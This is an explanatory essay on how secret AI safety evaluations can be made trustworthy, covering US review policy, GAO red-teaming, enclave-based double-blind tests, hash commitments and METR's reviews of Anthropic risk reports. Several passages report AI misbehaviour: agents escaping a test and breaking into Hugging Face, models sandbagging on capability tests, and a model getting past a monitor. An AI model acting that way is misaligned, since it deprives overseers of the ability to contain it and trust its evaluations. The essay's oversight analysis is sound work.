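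Hacking ability is harder to express as a single number. The usual public substitute is the amount of computing used to train a model, but more efficient training can produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A score on a classified test would mean little to anyone who hadn't seen the test. A description in words would be the most useful thing to publish. For example, the government could announce that the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Developers could use that description to plan, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

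The rules need very little secrecy. Attackers gain nothing from knowing when the 30 days begin, who makes the final decision or how a company can appeal. The reasons for a particular decision may describe a weakness that hasn't been fixed, but the government can leave that part out until it is.

CAISI's DeepSeek report contained none of these three secrets. CAISI published the scores and the method but kept PortBench's questions private. Anyone with the skill and money could run the public tests on DeepSeek's model, so halting publication hid little from a foreign government. But it deprived ordinary buyers of an independent check on a developer's claims.

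In November, a different part of the government showed that even alarming test results can be made public. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of all four, each in under 12 hours of testing, and obtained information that could help somebody attack people with explosives or damage the electrical grid.

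GAO published these findings on November 18. It withheld the prompts and methods, and the detailed findings don't show which product did what. It also said it had run too few trials to compare the four companies. The report therefore doesn't help people choose a chatbot, but in it GAO told Congress and the public that the safeguards could fail, without revealing how to defeat them.

### The case for keeping quiet

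The administration has offered little public argument beyond the grounds in its October letter. Its best defence, which Semafor makes, is that the review exists to give the government a head start. If a new model can find flaws in software that runs power stations, officials want to know before criminals do. Early warning could also help the government's own hackers.

This is a strong argument for waiting until defenders have fixed the flaws, but it never applied to the rules.

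Developers are lending the government unreleased products under an order that provides for confidentiality, and they may cooperate more freely if they trust it to be discreet. This is another possible defence of the secrecy, but the government can protect a company's secrets and still publish its own procedures, just as tax offices keep people's tax returns private and publish the tax code.

Some observers also see value in the classified test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous model is a stronger foundation for oversight than President Biden's 2023 order. A good secret test may well make people safer than no test, but it would be more useful if the companies and hospitals relying on these models knew roughly what it covered.

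### What the critics say

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that secrecy defeats the purpose of outside testing, which is to give people a second opinion on the developer's claims. If something goes wrong, a hospital also needs to know whether it set the model up badly or the model already had a flaw. Cato asks whether a developer would still be liable for a false safety claim if the government had approved the model, a question that public information doesn't answer.

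Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that outsiders can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good. They also can't see who helped write the framework. Critics can't read it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are under review, had a say in it by commenting on a draft.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating safety as a national security matter pushes aside other risks, including those to consumers and civil rights. This criticism is partly about the choice of test, because the order's benchmark measures hacking. Even if the government published all of it, people would not learn whether a model discriminates against job applicants. CAISI's old reports didn't cover everything either, but a civilian agency that publishes its work is better placed than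 the NSA to add subjects like discrimination.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong, and independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that other developers could learn from both, but they can't tell whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap.

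### Favouritism is hard to rule out

When the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell a fair decision from a corrupt one. If one company's model passes review in a week and a rival's takes a month, the first model may be safer, or its developer may have better political connections. Neither the companies that lose out nor honest officials can prove whether the decision was fair.

A lot of money depends on who gets early access. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have it. A bank with early access can find and fix its weaknesses before its competitors do, and a security company can sell protection against attacks its rivals haven't seen yet. The government has not published how it chooses these organisations.

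This administration has given people particular reasons for suspicion. The Brennan Center notes that some developers made large donations to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. And when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the government responded by banning the company's products from federal agencies and calling it a security risk. In August, federal judge Rita Lin found that this was unlawful retaliation. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* quotes her conclusion that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

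That case was about the ban and the security label, and it did not decide whether the June export controls were lawful. Nobody has shown publicly that the review framework favours anyone. OpenAI, which has had a much easier relationship with the White House, also had to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. Still, Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that an administration with this record should not be trusted blindly. Published criteria would let courts and rival companies check whether similar models got similar treatment.

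### What Britain does differently

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests many of the same models and also keeps its dangerous material private, but more of its findings reach the public. In July, Transformer compared the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 to those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found, but none that CAISI had found.

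Part of the reason is money. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has nearly six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the budget gap at about eight to one, probably because it leaves out a loan that raises CAISI's funding this year from $10 million to about $15 million. CAISI may also have found weaknesses that developers fixed and never mentioned. A short list in a developer's report is therefore poor evidence of how good an evaluator is and better evidence of how much the public gets to see.

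However, UK AISI can't force anyone to hand over a model, and in September it nearly lost access to the newest ones. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic explained that only American organisations had access.

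Later that month, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* notes that UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits the policy only if American testers had already finished testing the model.

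It is understandable that the United States would want to test first, and a few weeks' delay would do little harm if the British institute still got the model before the public did. But if American testing took all the time before a release, British testers could report a weakness only after customers were exposed to it. With CAISI no longer publishing its results, the public might then have had no government findings on a new American model when it went on sale.

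The White House dropped the request within weeks, The Straits Times reported on October 12 in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the same day that the institute would keep its early access. He was confident about testing the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last, because Britain relies on another country's technology (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

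## How can outsiders trust a test they are not allowed to see?

Outsiders can check parts of a secret test without reading its questions. If the evaluator publishes a short code in advance, anyone can later confirm that the test didn't change. Special hardware can let an evaluator test a closed model without seeing the model or revealing the questions. An independent reviewer can examine the hidden material and report on it. All of these methods still require some trust, and the people who offer them don't always say how much.

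### What each side fears

A test of a closed model involves two parties with something to protect. The evaluator doesn't want to hand over its questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. The model owner *M* and the evaluator *E* each have a set *P* of things they want to keep from the other, and a set *R* of things they need from the other. The problem occurs when

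$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. With an open-weight model the problem mostly disappears, because the evaluator can download the model and test it in private.

The developer's most valuable secret is usually the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also hide their training methods from competitors, and the details of their safeguards from people who might defeat them. Less respectably, a developer may keep its training data secret to avoid copyright claims, or stay vague about versions so that it can submit a better-behaved model for testing than the one it sells.

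The evaluator fears that the developer will train on the questions or that dangerous material will leak, and it may also want to hide its method. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, then changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

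Evaluators and developers also have reasonable demands of each other. An evaluator needs to know exactly which version of a model it is testing, and may need one without safeguards. A developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way for the developer to check is to watch everything the evaluator does, but that reveals the test questions.

At present, most evaluators send their questions to the developer's servers and can't verify a developer's promise not to keep a record of them. They also have little bargaining power, because testing is mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. The only protection they have is to hold back their best questions, which is why the makers of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on their "semi-private" puzzles and not on the fully private ones.

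Evaluators have a decent reason to let the developer see more, because it may be able to help them. After METR audited one of its early models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but think evaluators could get most of the benefit from better access and more information about the model. Evaluators might then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but that seems acceptable if it keeps them independent.

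### A test inside a locked machine

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test designed to solve this problem. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe it as the first of its kind on a proprietary model of this class. ("Double-blind" here means that neither side sees what the other owns, which is different from its meaning in a drug trial.) The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and there were two evaluators:

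- AVERI, a nonprofit institute that works on auditing AI companies, used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which try to get a model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The test took place in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment that keeps data private from the machine's operator and can prove which program it ran. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied the software that coordinates the two sides, called PySyft. The technical report, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, gives the procedure in seven steps:

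1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash, or fingerprint, of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange a fake model or fake prompts to practise with.
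5. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form.
6. Each side reads the other's code, with some parts possibly blacked out, and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on.

### What the signature proves

Step 3 depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to make a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it. The chip then signs all the hashes.

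The evaluator compares these hashes with the ones it expects, which it ideally gets by building the same software from public source code. If the software differs by even one character, the hashes won't match, and the evaluator doesn't send its questions. The evaluator also sends the enclave a fresh random number, which has to appear in the signed report. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could show the evaluator an old report from an honest machine.

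The signature proves that a genuine chip started a particular set of programs, but not that the programs are harmless. An enclave could produce a valid signature for a program that copies every question to Google, so somebody has to read the code.

Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They both read a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. They check that the enclave is running that program and then type in their balances. This works because they can both read the whole program. In a model test, however, the developer's code and the evaluator's marking code may also contain secrets.

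The proposed solution is to let each side black out the sensitive parts of its code, while another program checks that those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data outside, so the evaluator can approve code it hasn't fully read, knowing that the hidden parts can't leak its questions.

### What the parties learned, and what it cost

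Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's answers, and the evaluators never saw the weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and marked the answers in its run. It then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few numbers. The public got a description of the method but no score, so customers learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

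Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%, citing earlier measurements by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. The larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and reading code. A rehearsal in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, had used only public material, namely GPT-2 (a model from 2019) and five rows of a biology dataset. The calculation took just over a minute.

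The 2026 trial improved on that, but it was still small. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, which had been generally available for over a year and fitted on one graphics processor. The largest models need many machines, all of which would have to be protected. Tests of agents may be harder still, because an agent often needs the internet and the enclave is supposed to keep data from getting out.

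### Google in the middle

The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against the customer. This is usually reasonable, since neither gains much from cheating, but in this trial the cloud company also owned the model.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. Google's services both sign and verify the report meant to reassure the evaluator. Outsiders can't independently reproduce the operating system's builds, because these require private signing keys. Rewriting the model to use only open-source parts was too much work, so some of Google's own code remained that nobody could fully inspect or check against the approved list. AVERI knew this when it decided to proceed.

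Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturers, who keep their lowest-level software secret. OpenMined, which makes PySyft, also has some ties to Google. The report lists its lead author, Andrew Trask, under both organizations, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google for early funding.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The arrangement protects AVERI much better than a promise not to keep records would, but Google's announcement overstates how complete that protection is. Using a cloud that Google doesn't own, such as the Microsoft cloud used in the 2024 rehearsal, would remove much of the doubt.

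The seven steps also don't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. Llama 4 showed why this matters. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary ID, which would identify it without revealing how it works. Eventually, a developer could publish a hash of the weights and run its commercial service in enclaves that report the same hash.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its own test, because the hashes would no longer match. But in their description, the machine computes the hashes as the software loads, so it would have to keep checking them to catch a model that changed something later.

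### Proving that nobody changed the test

Hashes are also useful without an enclave. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

An evaluator can publish a hash of its test, a code computed from the file, before testing the first model, as in the sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose. After the test is released, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the evaluator hasn't favored a developer by adding easy questions or removing ones its model answered badly.

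A short secret needs extra protection. Suppose a government wants to commit to a pass mark between 0 and 100 without revealing it. If it published the hash of the number alone, anybody could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. It should therefore join the pass mark *m* to a long random string *r* and publish

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where *H* is the hash function and the two bars mean "followed by". It reveals *r* and *m* later. The NSA could do this today with its secret threshold for covered frontier models. Once it replaced the test, rival companies could check that officials hadn't moved the threshold between one company's model and the next.

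The evaluator can also commit to each question separately. It adds a random string to each question and hashes the result to get a code. It then hashes these codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until only one code remains, which it publishes. To prove later that a particular question was in the test, it releases the question, its random string and a few neighbouring codes (nine are enough for a test of 300 questions). The evaluator can release 50 harmless questions this way and prove that they were in the test, while the other 250 stay secret.

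An evaluator could still cheat by committing to ten versions of a test and later revealing the most convenient one. To prevent this, it should publish all its hashes in one numbered list. A hash also doesn't show that the evaluator ran the test it committed to, or marked it honestly. If the marking took place inside an enclave, the enclave could sign a statement containing the hash of the test, the hash of the weights and the score. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff marked the answers themselves, so even if they had published a score, outsiders would have had to trust their marking.

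### Public questions with hidden answers

*Hashmarks*, the 2023 paper that warned about a bioterrorism answer key, proposes that experts publish the questions but only a hash of each answer. A developer runs its own model on the questions, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches. It can do this without sharing the model or seeing the experts' answer key.

The main weakness is that people can guess the answers. The experts can slow them down by choosing a hash function that takes, say, one second per guess. If an answer could be any of a million chemical names, trying them all then takes about 12 days on one processor, or 17 minutes on a thousand rented ones. The method is useless for multiple-choice tests, because trying all four options takes only four seconds.

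Hashing the answers works best when each question has a huge number of possible answers, but answers to such questions are hard to match exactly. If the expert wrote "sulfuric acid" and the model writes "sulphuric acid", the hashes differ and the model gets no credit. The experts can set strict rules for the form of an answer, but the test then partly measures whether the model follows those rules.

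A worse problem arises with dangerous subjects, because anyone can use the hash to check whether an answer is correct. Beginners find it hard to check a model's answers themselves, but with the hash, someone who gets 20 different suggestions from a chatbot can find out in 20 seconds which one, if any, the experts agree with. The questions are also public, so the method is unsuitable when the questions themselves are dangerous. Hashmarks seems more suitable for technical questions that are awkward to publish in full than for the most dangerous biological ones.

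### Reviewers who can look inside

For most secret tests, outsiders will have to rely on someone who has seen the material, such as an official with security clearance or an independent expert whose contract forbids disclosure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the questions. They expect developers to resist this because it would take away some of their control. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but consider this unfeasible for now.

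How much a reviewer can find out depends on what the developer lets them see. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, use three levels of access to a model:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers and basic documents | Basic checks and a search for weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also some internal data, further training of the model and fuller documents | Better estimates of what the model can do |
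| AL3, "white-box" | Also the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings | The most accurate assessment of risk |

They also rate the danger of each kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an attacker could remove the safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Permission only to ask the model questions is among the least dangerous, though a thief could still collect enough answers to train a rough copy.

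Their recommended controls include vetting staff, making login details expire automatically, and recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions. Most of these are sensible, but a developer that reviews the sessions will see the questions. The controls are mainly meant to protect the developer, the imbalance that Bucknall and colleagues complain about. The two sides could ask a third party to hold the recordings and open them only if it suspects a breach.

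A similar scale would be useful for access to a secret test. At the lowest level, a reviewer would see only the design and statistics; at the middle level, a random sample of questions and answers; and at the highest level, everything. Even a small sample can reveal widespread errors. If 30 of a test's 300 answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If only three are wrong, the chance is about 19%. About a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors, so a competent mathematician given 20 random problems would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

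### Who pays the reviewer?

A reviewer who depends on the developer for money or access may go easy on it. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AVERI took no compensation for the Gemini test. He has suggested funding audits on a larger scale by having companies pool their money, or by having the audited company pay without choosing the auditor.

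The developer may also limit what the reviewer can investigate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three reviewers study the incident on its premises for six days. The reviewers reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, which other developers would like to know. MINT Research could report this limit because the reviewers had disclosed it. Every reviewer should publish such limits.

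A law can strengthen the reviewer's position. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish a summary. These developers can't refuse to be audited, though they may still look for the most lenient auditor.

### METR reads what Anthropic withheld

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could judge what the public was missing. Anthropic also gave METR non-public evidence for a March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report (METR, 2026). In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. METR later updated that review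 and published both versions, with an account of the changes.

The October 2026 review is the best example of what a reviewer can add. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report. One section concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them) was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

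Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outsiders still don't know what the examples were. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of how a model got past a monitor could help someone repeat it. But METR could report which conclusion the hidden evidence supported without revealing the evidence itself. This is far more useful than a blacked-out paragraph, which leaves readers to guess whether the missing text is harmless or embarrassing.

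The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but a hurried reader may remember only that the risk is low. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

METR also tells readers how much the deleted information matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that no further deleted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, some of the findings that most influenced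 that study's conclusions about risk had been deleted, so its readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement.

Every review of secret material should include a statement like this. It could also give the number of deletions, who asked for them, and whether they make the public version look better or worse than the full evidence. Readers still can't check METR's reading of the withheld examples, so a second reviewer with the same access and no connection to METR would help.

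### Publishing a test after its retirement

When an evaluator retires an ordinary private test, it can release the whole test so that outsiders can check the answer key as well as the hash. MLCommons makes retirement easier by keeping a reserve of unused prompts to replace old ones.

An expert panel would still have to decide which questions from a dangerous or classified test are safe to release. If the evaluator has committed to each question separately, it can prove that the released ones come from the original test.

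The evaluator could mislead people by releasing only its best questions. The panel should therefore decide which questions are safe to release without considering their quality. It should also report whether models did about as well on the released questions as on the secret ones. If they scored 70% on the released questions and 35% on the secret ones, the released questions are a poor guide to the whole test.

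The government's normal declassification timetable is too slow for this. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), a US official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassifying it, usually within 25 years. Information from a 2026 test could therefore stay secret until 2051, when few people will care how 2026 models performed. The NSA could instead choose an event, such as the day it replaces the test, and then publish whatever its panel considers safe.

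Evaluators should also save the models' answers. Developers withdraw old closed models, so by the time a test becomes public, it may be impossible to rerun it on the same model. Outsiders could at least grade the saved answers again.

### A well-guarded test can still be a bad one

An evaluator could do all of this perfectly and still use a test that measures the wrong thing. MLCommons warns that a good result on its AILuminate benchmark, the source of AVERI's prompts, doesn't mean a model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to mark, so they aren't what real users type. The results also vary considerably with the choice of prompts. Putting the prompts in an enclave doesn't fix these problems, so the test's design still needs to be public for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good.

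*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly on it, perhaps to improve its chances of release. An enclave would then correctly certify a score that understates the model's abilities.

Officials may also fail to act on a result. CAISI's testing apparently had little influence on the June order against Anthropic's models. METR can call a risk report inadequate, but it can't make Anthropic delay a model. A government can make results harder to ignore by announcing before the test what it will do if a model fails. If officials then do nothing about a failure, the public will know they broke their own rule, provided somebody is allowed to publish the result.
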